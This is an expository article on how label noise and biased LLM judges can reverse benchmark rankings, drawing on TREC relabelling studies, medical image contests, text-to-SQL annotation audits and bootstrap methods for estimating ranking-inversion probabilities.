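Many current tests require free-form answers, which nobody can check against a stored label. Test builders often use another language model, usually called an LLM judge, to mark each answer or pick the better of two. The judge's verdict replaces the label. Because the judge reads the answer before giving its verdict, its mistakes can depend on which model wrote the answer.

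Label noise can favour the worse model when models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Kim and colleagues then used one model as the grader, taking its answers as the answer key for the others. This lowered the scores of models more accurate than the grader, because the key marked their right answers wrong wherever the grader had made a mistake. It inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the grader's own provider. In the flip condition, q_b is low wherever the grader shares the worse model's mistakes.

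Graders also favour text like their own when there is no answer key. This bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may just write the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a grader ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven graders did.

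The bias differed widely between models, at 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, estimated from the share of rivals it ranked below itself, while the other graders ranked the same answers at about 4.7. In the combined ranking of all eight graders, the models from second to sixth place had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, so a bias of one place is enough to change their order.

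Hiding the authors' names did not help much. Ansari and colleagues measured a bias of 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, on the same questions. Graders seem to respond to the text itself, and they may prefer text they find predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models as graders on pairs of answers, with no grader judging its own output. Graders from every family favoured their own family's answers more than other graders did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. They also assigned their own family's text about twice the probability per token (the word fragments that models process) that they assigned to text from other families. Accounting for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. This does not show that predictability causes the preference, since better answers might also be more predictable.

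Ansari and colleagues also found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for the question, grader, author and order of presentation. It isn't clear how much of this is bias, because longer answers may contain more useful medical information and the physicians' own review was incomplete. However, Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some graders gave high scores to long clinical answers even when they were paired with unrelated questions.

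Models differ in how much they favour their own output when grading. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a positive self-bias in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some weaker Claude models and a negative one in Llama 3 8B. The self-bias was about as large as the 0.02 difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference on the Arena-Hard benchmark ranged from −38% to +90% depending on the grader. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every vision-language model it tested favoured its own output, and that models built on Qwen mostly favoured one another. Because the biases differ so much in size and direction, they are unlikely to cancel when models grade one another.

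### What a change of grader does to the order

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models re-judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and compared these rankings with the ranking from the users' votes.

| Grader | Kendall's τ with the users' ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
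|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

The median was 0.67. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim had predicted that it would be above 0.8. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own provider. Haiku marked its provider's systems down, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its own provider, OpenAI.

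The users' votes record preferences, so a swapped pair isn't necessarily a grader's mistake. With only nine systems, random mistakes at each grader's observed rate could also have produced any of these values of τ. The better evidence of bias is that more verdicts didn't help. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs of systems on which users had the clearest preference and drew samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to reproduce the users' choice reliably on 16 pairs, Opus on eight, Sonnet on six, and Haiku and Flash-Lite on one each.

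*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared how different graders ranked ten models. On Arena-Hard, the Gemini grader ordered about eight of the 45 pairs differently from one Claude grader and about 13 differently from another. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the table, where the models were close. Only the Gemini grader ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude graders ranked it below. On AlpacaEval, the graders agreed much more closely, with τ between 0.87 and 0.96.

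### When a grader's bias cancels out

Defenders of automatic grading reply that a ranking needs only the right order. A grader can be too generous or too strict, or disagree with people on many answers, and still rank the models correctly if it treats them all alike. For example, Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with individual votes only modestly better than chance, with Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) at 0.27 and 0.30, but each swapped only two pairs of models.

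Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula that shows when the defence works. Let θ be a model's true accuracy. The grader accepts a correct answer with probability q₁ and rejects a wrong one with probability q₀. The model's expected score is

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for two models, the gap between their measured scores is the true gap multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. The scores then rank the models correctly as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

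Suppose a lenient grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Model A, at 80% true accuracy, scores 82.0%, and model B, at 78%, scores 80.7%. Both scores are too high, but the order is right. Now suppose the grader accepts 40% of B's wrong answers, perhaps because it is biased towards B's writing style. B's score rises to 82.9%, above A's 82.0%.

The defence therefore requires equal error rates for every model, however high the overall accuracy. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in a measured difference equals the difference between the two sides' signed errors. A signed error is the number of wrongly accepted answers minus the number wrongly rejected, as a share of all answers. Crayton studied how often models made unsupported claims under different prompts. The automatic scorer had a high F1 score (a combined measure of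 missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916 on a balanced sample, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. In one comparison, the difference was 9.3 points according to the automatic scorer and 2.3 according to the reference grader, which was also a language model. None of the three differences that Crayton checked on matched cases changed sign.

Test builders can make some grader biases affect all models equally. When Awuni and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, the graders chose whichever came first 78% of the time. Averaging the two orders stops this bias from favouring either model, but it also turns every inconsistent verdict into a tie, discarding any real preference in it. A preference for long answers affects models equally only if they write at similar length, and a grader's preference for its own model family does so only if all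 or none of the models belong to that family.

Simulations that flip verdicts at random can't show whether the condition holds. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering many countries, flipped verdicts at random 1,000 times and found that the rankings stayed stable, with an average Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of at least 0.933. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

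Fiedler found that two graders ranked a pair of models in the wrong order on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind and the other 11.5 points behind. The graders could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. They accepted its right answers only 9 and 18 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, against 38 and 53 points for Qwen. A preference for models from the same family does not explain the error, since the second grader was itself a Gemma model. On mathematics questions, the graders treated the two models much more alike, and Gemma's true lead was only 0.3 points. Both graders still put Qwen ahead, by 4.6 and 3.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded a tie.

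## How often do rankings flip when test sets are labelled again?

The calculations so far need a noise rate, which is unknown for most test sets. A more direct approach is to collect a second set of labels, score the same models again and count the pairs that change order. Search researchers have done this since the 1960s with mostly reassuring results, but results from medical imaging and some recent AI benchmarks are less reassuring.

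### Search systems at TREC

Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, carried out the best-known experiment, using 48 topics from TREC-4 (1995). According to NIST's *Experiment 1*, one primary and two secondary assessors independently judged documents for each topic, and 14 people took part in total.

Assessors often disagreed about which documents were relevant. For TREC-4, Sanderson and colleagues cite an overlap between assessors of 0.42 to 0.49. Overlap is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant.

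Any of the three assessors could have supplied the official labels for any topic, so the data contain 3⁴⁸ (about 8 × 10²²) equally plausible label sets. Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* describes ranking the TREC-4 systems under different combinations of these labels. The systems were ranked by mean average precision (MAP), which rewards a system for placing relevant documents early in its results. NIST's *Consistency* gives the mean τ between these rankings as 0.938, so about 3% of pairs of systems changed places. Results were similar with other queries, scores and types of assessor.

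The scores did change with the assessor. Voorhees considers this harmless because the collections exist to compare systems and a score means little outside its own collection.

Later experiments broadly agree. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) gives a range for τ of 0.89 to 0.95 for Voorhees's work on TREC-4 and TREC-6, where the University of Waterloo supplied the second set of labels. At TREC-8, three judges marked the answers to 198 questions, so there were 3¹⁹⁸ ways to choose one judge per question. NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* describes sampling 100,003 of them. TREC counted an average of 15 swapped pairs among the resulting rankings, with a mean τ of 0.963, which implies about 41 systems and 820 pairs.

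### Why τ came out so high

Lesk and Salton found that assessors agreed on only about a third of relevant documents, but that the order of systems barely changed. Palotti and colleagues recount two explanations that Lesk and Salton gave in the 1960s. The first is that a system's score averages over many queries, so individual disagreements tend to cancel. The second is that assessors mainly disagree about borderline documents. Sanderson and colleagues add that assessors agree more about documents that systems rank near the top, which count most in the score.

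A third reason is that a set of experimental search engines usually includes excellent, mediocre and poor ones, and no plausible change of labels will put a poor one above an excellent one. Such pairs can make up most of the pairs compared.

Suppose 20 systems are evenly spaced, and the true gap between neighbours equals one standard deviation of the noise in a measured gap. If the noise is normal and independent between measurements, each measurement orders two neighbours correctly 84% of the time, so two measurements disagree about them 27% of the time. Systems two places apart flip 4.4% of the time, systems three places apart 0.3%, and the rest almost never. There are 19 neighbouring pairs among the 190, and the expected number of flips is

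19 × 0.267 + 18 × 0.044 + 17 × 0.003 ≈ 5.9.

In the example, 3.1% of pairs flip, which gives a τ of 0.938. So τ can be as high as Voorhees's even when any given system has a more than one-in-four chance of swapping with its neighbour. Among the best five systems, 12% of pairs flip and τ is 0.76.

The choice of systems therefore affects the result. Before testing how assessors' drift affects rankings, Sanderson and colleagues discarded the 20 lowest-scoring of 80 runs (a run is one system's submitted results), because experimental systems may contain bugs. A broken system comes last whatever the labels, so keeping those runs would have raised τ without making the order of the good systems more stable.

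### A modern search test

Voorhees's assessors worked from topics with a description and a narrative that said what counted as relevant, but many newer tests have neither. TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track used short queries from Bing, short passages and four grades of relevance. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) relabelled its 43 queries in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* to see whether Voorhees's result still held.

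They assigned each query two new annotators from a group of eight academics who work on search. The annotators judged every passage that the original assessor had graded "related" or higher, plus a sample of those graded irrelevant. Agreement was poor, with Fleiss' κ (a version of Cohen's κ for more than two annotators) between 0.17 and 0.28 on the four grades, and between 0.31 and 0.44 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not.

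Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous queries. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a person worried about a sibling's future. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the conditions and wanted only the connection between them, so this annotator rejected nearly every passage. Both readings are reasonable, and the test includes no information about which one is right.

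The order of the systems changed somewhat more than in Voorhees's experiment. Rankings from the new annotators had a mean τ of 0.879 with the official ranking, so about 6% of pairs swapped. When Parry and colleagues also included the original assessor's labels, as Voorhees had, τ was 0.897, so about 5% of pairs swapped. This τ should be higher because the mixed label sets share some labels with the official one.

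Systems that used a large language model to reorder results, or that had learned from one, moved most in the ranking, while older systems that match words hardly moved. One that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple word-matching engine fell significantly. Parry and colleagues also sampled 10,000 label sets and recorded how often each pair of systems changed order. Some language-model systems often swapped places with another neural system even though their average scores were far apart. Random label noise would mostly swap systems with close scores, so this pattern suggests that the two kinds of system respond differently to a change of annotators.

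Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same labels have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. Their data are consistent with this but do not establish it. But they attribute the GPT-4o system's fall mainly to its tendency to rely on the order in which it receives the results.

They also treated the new annotators as search systems, ranking the passages by their grades and scoring these rankings on the official labels. They used nDCG@10, which measures how well the first ten results are ordered and has a maximum of 1. The best combination of annotators scored about 0.81. The leading search systems score 0.78 to 0.80, so they can improve only slightly before a higher score no longer clearly means better search.

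### When a different kind of person supplies the labels

Palotti and colleagues studied a test from the 2015 CLEF eHealth campaign, a European evaluation of search for health information. Five medical students, paid €20 an hour, had judged web pages for 66 queries from people trying to understand symptoms. The researchers then collected labels from unpaid medical students, as a class exercise, and from lay volunteers. They ranked 42 runs with each set of labels and calculated τ between each new ranking and the one based on the paid students' labels.

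| Second set of labels | P@10 | MAP | RBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another paid student, on 13 of the 66 queries | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Unpaid medical students, 44 queries | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Laypeople, 44 queries | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Random labels, 44 queries | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

P@10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and RBP (rank-biased precision) is a similar measure that gives earlier results more weight.

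Replacing one paid student with another swapped at most 5% of pairs. Using unpaid students swapped 10% to 18%, and using laypeople swapped 13% to 17%. The first comparison overstates the stability because only 13 queries had two paid assessors, and the labels for the other 53 were identical in both rankings.

When runs were ranked by MAP, the ranking from the unpaid students' labels had a τ of 0.64 with the official ranking, hardly higher than the 0.60 from random labels. Random labels give a τ well above zero, probably because some runs return more of the judged pages than others and so score higher whatever the labels are.

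The paid students seem to have judged whether a page supported the correct diagnosis for the case described, while the unpaid students mostly judged whether it matched the words of the query. On the queries they shared with one of the paid students, the unpaid students gave an average grade of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.17 for that student. Pay may not explain the difference, since the unpaid students also had no training and little time. The laypeople had training and no time limit, but their rankings differed about as much.

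An earlier study by Bailey and colleagues, summarised by Palotti and colleagues, found a similar pattern. It used 33 topics from TREC's 2007 Enterprise track and three kinds of judge. Replacing the experts who had written the topics with other experts gave a τ of 0.96 or 0.94, depending on the score. Replacing them with people who were neither experts nor topic writers gave 0.73 or 0.66. The relabelling by Parry and colleagues shows a milder version of this pattern. On relevant-or-not labels, κ among the new annotators was between 0.34 and 0.47, but it dropped to about 0.3 when the original assessor was included.

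The type of annotator does not always change the ranking of systems. Palotti and colleagues also asked each group how easily a patient would understand each page, and differences between the groups on this question did not affect the ranking.

The choice of queries mattered about as much as the choice of annotator. The CLEF queries include several phrasings of each medical problem. One run ranked 8th on the full set of queries, 2nd on one set of phrasings and 20th on another.

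### Medical image contests

Researchers in medical imaging often compare methods through public contests. The most common task is segmentation, in which an algorithm outlines an organ or a tumour on a scan and the organisers compare its outline with one drawn by a person. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the segmentation contests of 2015 in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*.

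Four of the tasks had outlines from more than one annotator. Three of these had two annotators, which gives one pair each, and one had five, which gives ten pairs. For each of the 13 pairs, Maier-Hein and colleagues ranked the algorithms once against each annotator's outlines and checked whether the rankings differed. They did this with three measures. The Dice coefficient is twice the area (or volume) shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas (or volumes). The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from a point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. HD95 is a variant of the Hausdorff distance that leaves out the largest 5% of distances.

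| Measure | Annotator pairs with different rankings | Range of τ across the 13 pairs | Tasks in which the winner stayed first after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 15% (2 of 13) | 0.78 to 1 | 21% |
| Hausdorff distance | 46% (6 of 13) | −0.02 to 1 | 11% |
| HD95 | 62% (8 of 13) | 0.07 to 1 | 9% |

The percentages in the second column depend on whether two rankings match exactly, so they are not flip rates. A single swap makes two rankings different, so rankings of many algorithms can easily differ even when τ is high. The ranges of τ are more worrying. In the worst case under the Hausdorff distance, two annotators' outlines produced unrelated rankings. Under the Dice coefficient, the worst case had about 11% of pairs swapped.

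Ten of the 13 comparisons come from one task and reuse the same five annotators, so one unusual annotator can affect four of those ten. Maier-Hein and colleagues mention that in one contest the first annotator's outlines were radically different from everybody else's. The results show that changing the annotator can scramble a ranking, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

The last column draws on more data, 56 tasks, but measures how rankings change with the choice of test cases rather than with new labels. Maier-Hein and colleagues kept the labels fixed and resampled the test cases with replacement 1,000 times per task. Even with the Dice coefficient, the winner's position was stable in only about 12 of the 56 tasks. In one task, removing a single test case could put any of two-thirds of the losing teams first, depending on which case was removed.

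Maier-Hein and colleagues surveyed these contests up to 2016 and found a median of 20 test cases. With so few cases, the winner's lead is often within the noise, even without errors in the outlines. The choice of measure also has a large effect on the ranking. In one task, the algorithm that came last of ten by the Hausdorff distance came first by HD95.

### Corrected AI benchmarks

The largest changes so far come from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. The label for each test question is a query recorded as correct. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two popular tests with the help of an AI reviewer, leaving the final decisions to human experts. They found errors in 52.8% of a 498-item portion of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 items they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow.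 One BIRD question was about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the recorded query used a column that also counted kindergarten.

Researchers drew 100 items at random from BIRD's 1,534 development items, corrected the errors, and scored 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. Individual systems moved by up to nine places in either direction. One system, CHESS, rose from seventh place to first as its score increased from 62% to 81%.

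Jin and Zhu report a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between the rankings on the original 100 items and on all 1,534 items, and of 0.32 between the rankings on the original and corrected versions of the same 100 items. Under the usual normal approximation, these correlations correspond to about 17% and 39% of pairs swapped. Two unrelated rankings would differ on 50% of pairs. Correcting the labels therefore changed the order more than discarding 93% of the items did.

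The second correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 16 systems, and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7. Label errors may also not explain all of the movement. The experts rewrote ambiguous or incorrect questions as well as faulty queries, so the systems answered a different question on some items. The AI reviewer proposed corrected queries for the experts to accept or change, which might favour systems that write queries like the reviewer's. Even so, there is little reason to trust the original ranking from a test in which half the items contain errors.

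Corrections to a test of word meanings affected models more evenly. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports that human reviewers changed the labels of 211 items. On those items, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost five, a net gain of 185. No system could gain more than 211, so no rival can have gained more than 26 points relative to GPT-5.5 through the corrections. The effect on the ranking depends on how much two models' net gains differ.

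Many audits don't measure how often rankings flip. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found flawed items in Icelandic language tests but left to future work whether the flaws change the order of models, which can't be determined from an error rate alone.

Checking whether new labels change a ranking can be inexpensive, because the models don't have to be run again. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a relabelling of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Annotators reviewed 100 questions in each of 30 subjects, and the researchers took the models' answers from a public leaderboard. Since the answers were fixed, any change in the scores comes from the labels and the choice of questions. Anyone with new labels can run the same kind of check if benchmark builders publish each model's answers.

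In image classification, every model scored lower on the remade ImageNet test set, but their order stayed nearly the same. Several groups have also rechecked the labels on the original 50,000 validation images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compares two of these efforts. One found 11.1% of the labels wrong and the other 15.7%, and they agreed on whether the label was wrong for 86% of the images. Corrected labels are therefore noisy too, and two careful corrections could rank close models differently.

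Northcutt and colleagues, whose corrections reversed the order of models on the mislabelled images, also found little change across the whole ImageNet test.

### What separates stable rankings from unstable ones

The size of the gaps between scores explains much of the difference between these studies. TREC ranks systems of very uneven quality, each scored on dozens of topics with many judged documents, whereas a medical contest may have ten similar algorithms and 20 scans. A τ for the whole table is therefore of little use for judging whether the leader is really better than the runner-up. The relevant figure is the flip rate among models with similar scores.

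The measure matters because it determines how many labels a score depends on. Accuracy gives every label the same weight. The Hausdorff distance can depend on a single point of an outline, so if two annotators draw one corner slightly differently, an algorithm's result on that scan may change. The search score P@10 uses only the labels of a run's first ten results for each query, or 660 labels per run for the 66 CLEF queries. MAP also depends on which other documents are relevant. But no search measure was always the most stable. In the CLEF data, P@10 was more stable than MAP when unpaid students supplied the labels and less stable when laypeople did.

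Annotators who share training and instructions usually produce similar rankings even when they disagree on many items. This is good evidence that random disagreement has a limited effect on rankings, but it does not rule out a shared bias. The large changes in the CLEF and Enterprise studies appeared only when a different kind of annotator labelled the items. Relabelling by a new group with its own reading of the task is therefore a better test of a ranking than relabelling by more people from the original group.

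Rankings also become fragile as models approach the score that a perfect model would get on the flawed labels. Suppose a test has 1,000 items with two possible labels each, and 50 items are labelled wrongly. A perfect model scores 950. Model A gives the true answer on 940 of the correctly labelled items and 45 of the others, while model B does so on 930 and 30. A is better, with 985 true answers to B's 960. But a model gets a point on a wrongly labelled item only when its answer is wrong, so A's recorded score is 940 + 5 = 945 and B's is 930 + 20 = 950. B ranks above A and ties with a perfect model.

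The same 50 wrong labels could not reverse the order of two weaker models that get 700 and 600 of the correctly labelled items right. Even if the worse model matched all 50 wrong labels and the better model matched none, the better model would still lead by 50 items.

Tests get closer to that ceiling as models improve, because better models make fewer genuine mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that 28% of the ImageNet images that ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, gets wrong have a wrong label. The share rises to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the main analysis get wrong.

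Wrong labels of that last kind lower every model's score without changing the order, since no model gets the point. This may be why the ranking on ImageNet-Hard, a test built from images that an earlier model failed, hardly changed when researchers corrected the labels of its ImageNet pictures. Before the correction, about 32% of those pictures had no correct label among the accepted answers.

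## How can the chance of a flip be computed from the uncertainty in the labels?

Few test builders can afford to label a test set twice. Most have one set of labels, perhaps with some idea of how reliable they are, and want to know how easily the order of two models could change. This depends on the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores, which can be calculated with a standard rule from metrology.

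### Combining the uncertainty in two scores

When someone computes a result from several measurements, the errors in the measurements carry over to the result. NIST's *Combining uncertainty components* gives the general formula, known as the law of propagation of uncertainty. It has one term for each measurement's own uncertainty and one for each pair of measurements. The second kind depends on the covariance, which is positive if the errors in the two measurements tend to rise and fall together. For the difference between two scores, the law reduces to

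u²(s_A − s_B) = u²(s_A) + u²(s_B) − 2 cov(s_A, s_B),

where u is the standard deviation of the error. The last term vanishes if the two errors are uncorrelated.

The errors in two scores from the same test are almost always correlated. If the sampled items happen to be hard, both scores fall. A wrong label on an item that both models answered correctly also lowers both scores.

In the running example, A alone is right on 6% of items and B alone on 4%. If both are right on 74% and both wrong on 16%, their true accuracies are 80% and 78%. With 10% label noise, the expected scores are 74.0% and 72.4%, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. On 1,000 new items, each score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.75. After subtracting the covariance term, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and the chance of ranking B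 first is 5.5%, the same figure found earlier by counting discordant items. Without the covariance term, the standard deviation would be 1.98 points, which would put the expected gap only 0.8 standard deviations above zero and raise the chance to 21%.

Noise in the shared labels would create some correlation between the models' scores even if the models had nothing else in common. If A and B made independent mistakes, their scores would have a correlation of 0 with clean labels and 0.15 with 10% noise.

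*Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (Pernot and Savin, 2020) describes the same effect in a field where the labels are numbers. Chemists test approximate methods by comparing their predictions with reference values from experiments or more accurate calculations. A method's error on a molecule is the reference value minus the prediction, so a reference value that is too high raises every method's error by the same amount. When the mistakes in the reference values are larger than the methods' own mistakes, the methods' errors become strongly correlated.

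Ignoring the covariance understates the chance of a wrong order only if the covariance is negative, for example when one model does well on the items where the other does badly. In one of Pernot and Savin's datasets, the errors of one method were negatively correlated with those of four others, but the correlations between the methods' scores were all positive or zero.

### The ranking inversion probability

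The formula is awkward for scores other than simple averages, because the uncertainties and the covariance often have no known formula of their own. Estimating each term separately and then combining them adds up the errors of the estimates, and covariances are sensitive to outliers. Pernot and Savin therefore estimate the chance of a reversal directly, with a paired bootstrap:

1. From a test of N items, draw N at random with replacement, keeping both methods' results on each drawn item together.
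2. Compute both scores on the drawn items and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat many times. Pernot and Savin used 1,000 rounds.
4. Count the rounds in which the difference has the opposite sign to the one on the original test.

The ranking inversion probability is the share of rounds in which the ranking reverses. Drawing the two models' results on each item as a pair accounts for the covariance between their scores, because a hard item or a wrong label is then counted in both scores or in neither.

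The inversion probability is close to half the two-sided p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two methods were really equal. Pernot and Savin compute the p-value with a bootstrap method from Wilcox and Erceg-Hurn, which splits ties evenly between the positive and negative differences, then doubles the smaller of the two shares. If ties are rare, the inversion probability is about half this p-value.

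Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 items, only A is right on 58 and only B is right on 42, so A leads by 16. The inversion probability is about 4.9%, the share of resampled tests that reverse the order. Another 1.1% produce a tie. Adding half the ties to the reversals gives 5.4%, and doubling that gives a two-sided p-value of about 11%.

Neither number is the chance that a repeat of the test would flip the result. A repeat adds its own errors to those in the first measurement, which doubles the variance. If we know nothing about the gap beyond the measured lead of 16, a repeat with new items and new labels has about a 13% chance of putting B first. This is higher than the 10% found earlier for two repeats because that calculation assumed an expected lead of 16, and here the true gap could be smaller.

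In a companion paper, Pernot and Savin applied the method to nine published chemistry datasets. One covers 222 molecules and nine methods for calculating the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. The three methods with the lowest average absolute error are B97-1 (0.85 kcal/mol), CAM-B3LYP (0.90) and PBE0 (0.92). The inversion probability is 29% for B97-1 against CAM-B3LYP and 12% for B97-1 against PBE0, so we can't tell from these data which of the three is best.

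The same dataset shows how much the covariance can matter. Pernot and Savin compared the methods by the error that each exceeds on only 5% of molecules, which is 2.7 kcal/mol for B97-1 and 3.3 kcal/mol for PBE0. If these two values were uncorrelated, the p-value would be 0.33 and the difference could easily be chance. The paired bootstrap, which accounts for the correlation, gives a p-value of 0.02, which corresponds to an inversion probability of about 1%.

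An inversion probability applies only to the score it was computed for. For example, CAM-B3LYP is more accurate than B97-1 on 67% of the molecules, but its average error is larger because it makes larger mistakes on the other 33%. The method also needs enough items. Pernot and Savin estimate that testing the 5% measure requires at least 60, and several published chemistry benchmarks are smaller.

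### When each item has one label

Drawing items at random accounts for random label noise, even though the labels never change. A discordant item with a wrong label counts as −1 instead of +1, and it keeps that value in every resampled test that includes it. The spread of the results across items therefore already reflects both the choice of items and the errors in their labels.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a language model's score into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. The total variance can be estimated from a single answer to each question, just as the total variance under label noise can be estimated from a single label per item.

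In the running example, a paired bootstrap on one set of labels estimates the lead's full variance of 99.7, of which labelling accounts for 36. Adding label noise would count it twice. Suppose an analyst knows that 10% of the labels are wrong and also reverses each label with a probability of 10% in each bootstrap round. The errors in the recorded labels have already shrunk the expected lead from 20 to 16, and the extra reversals shrink it again to 12.8. This double counting raises the estimated chance that the lead reverses from about 5.4% to about 10%.

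With one label per item, the bootstrap cannot split the total uncertainty into its two parts, so it cannot estimate how often relabelling the same items would reverse the order. In the example that probability is 0.5%, a tenth of the bootstrap figure. The bootstrap also cannot detect systematic error, because every resampled test contains the same biased labels. Pernot and Savin make the related point that the bootstrap estimates uncertainty reliably but reproduces any bias in the original data.

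The ordinary bootstrap also treats the items as independent, which can fail when each annotator labels many of them. Suppose ten annotators label 100 items each and have different habits that affect the comparison. For example, one marks long answers as correct more readily, which helps A, while another does the reverse. If these habits cancel on average but typically move A's lead by three items per batch of 100, the variance of the total lead nearly doubles, from about 100 to about 190. The true chance of a wrong order is then about 12%, but a bootstrap over items would give about 5%. Resampling whole annotators, with all their items, would capture the extra variance, although ten annotators are too few for a precise estimate.

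### Resampling annotators as well as items

If each item has several labels, the analyst can add a second level to the bootstrap. In each round, the analyst draws items with replacement, then, for each drawn item, draws annotators with replacement from those who labelled it. The analyst scores both models against the drawn labels, subtracts one score from the other, and counts reversals as before.

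Drawing items and then labels within each item also counts some of the label noise twice. Suppose five annotators label every item in the running example, each with 90% accuracy, and a model's score is its average agreement with the five. The expected lead is still 16. Its variance on 1,000 new items is 70.9, of which label noise contributes 7.2. A bootstrap that draws items and keeps all five labels of each estimates this total correctly, because the five-label averages already contain the noise. Drawing labels within items adds another 5.8, which raises the estimated chance of a wrong order from 2.9% to 3.4%. The exaggeration is small here but larger where labels vary more.

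The second level is more useful on its own, because drawing only the labels while keeping the items fixed estimates the variance that comes from relabelling. This requires more than one label per item. With K labels per item, the estimate is on average (K − 1)/K of the true variance, because the drawn labels vary around the average of the K collected labels instead of the true average. Multiplying the estimate by K/(K − 1) corrects this, which is a factor of 1.25 for five labels and 2 for two labels.

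If the same five people label every item, drawing labels separately for each item ignores the fact that each person's habits affect all of their labels. In that case, it is better to draw five annotators once per round and use their labels on all the items.

Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, compared several such schemes by simulation. They argue that standard statistical tests for paired data are unsuitable when human labels and both models' outputs all vary from one response to the next. Each simulated test has 1,000 items, and each item has five responses from humans and five from each of two models, all between 0 and 1. Every item has its own average and spread. Model A's responses follow the same distribution as the human ones, while model B's average on each item shifts by a random amount of up to ε, which was set to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3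 or 0.7.

To estimate a p-value from one test, Wein and colleagues pooled the two models' responses to each item and drew both models' responses from the pool to simulate two equally good models. They then compared the score differences in these draws with those in ordinary resampled tests. Because the test data came from a simulation they had built, they could also calculate a "true" p-value by drawing fresh data from the underlying distributions. For each of six ways of resampling, the table gives the difference between the estimated and "true" p-values, using whichever of up to eight scoring measures came closest.

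| What each round draws | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, keeping all five responses | 0.006 | 0.002 | under 0.00001 |
| Items, then five responses within each | 0.021 | 0.007 | under 0.00001 |
| Five responses within each item, items fixed | 0.022 | 0.003 | under 0.00001 |
| Items, then one random response within each | 0.053 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| One random response within each item, items fixed | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
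| Items, always using the first response | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.005 |

Drawing items and keeping all their responses was the most accurate method, as the double-counting argument suggests. Using only each item's first response was among the worst. An error of 0.06 is serious because researchers usually treat 0.05 as the threshold for a real difference. Once ε reached 0.3, every method was accurate.

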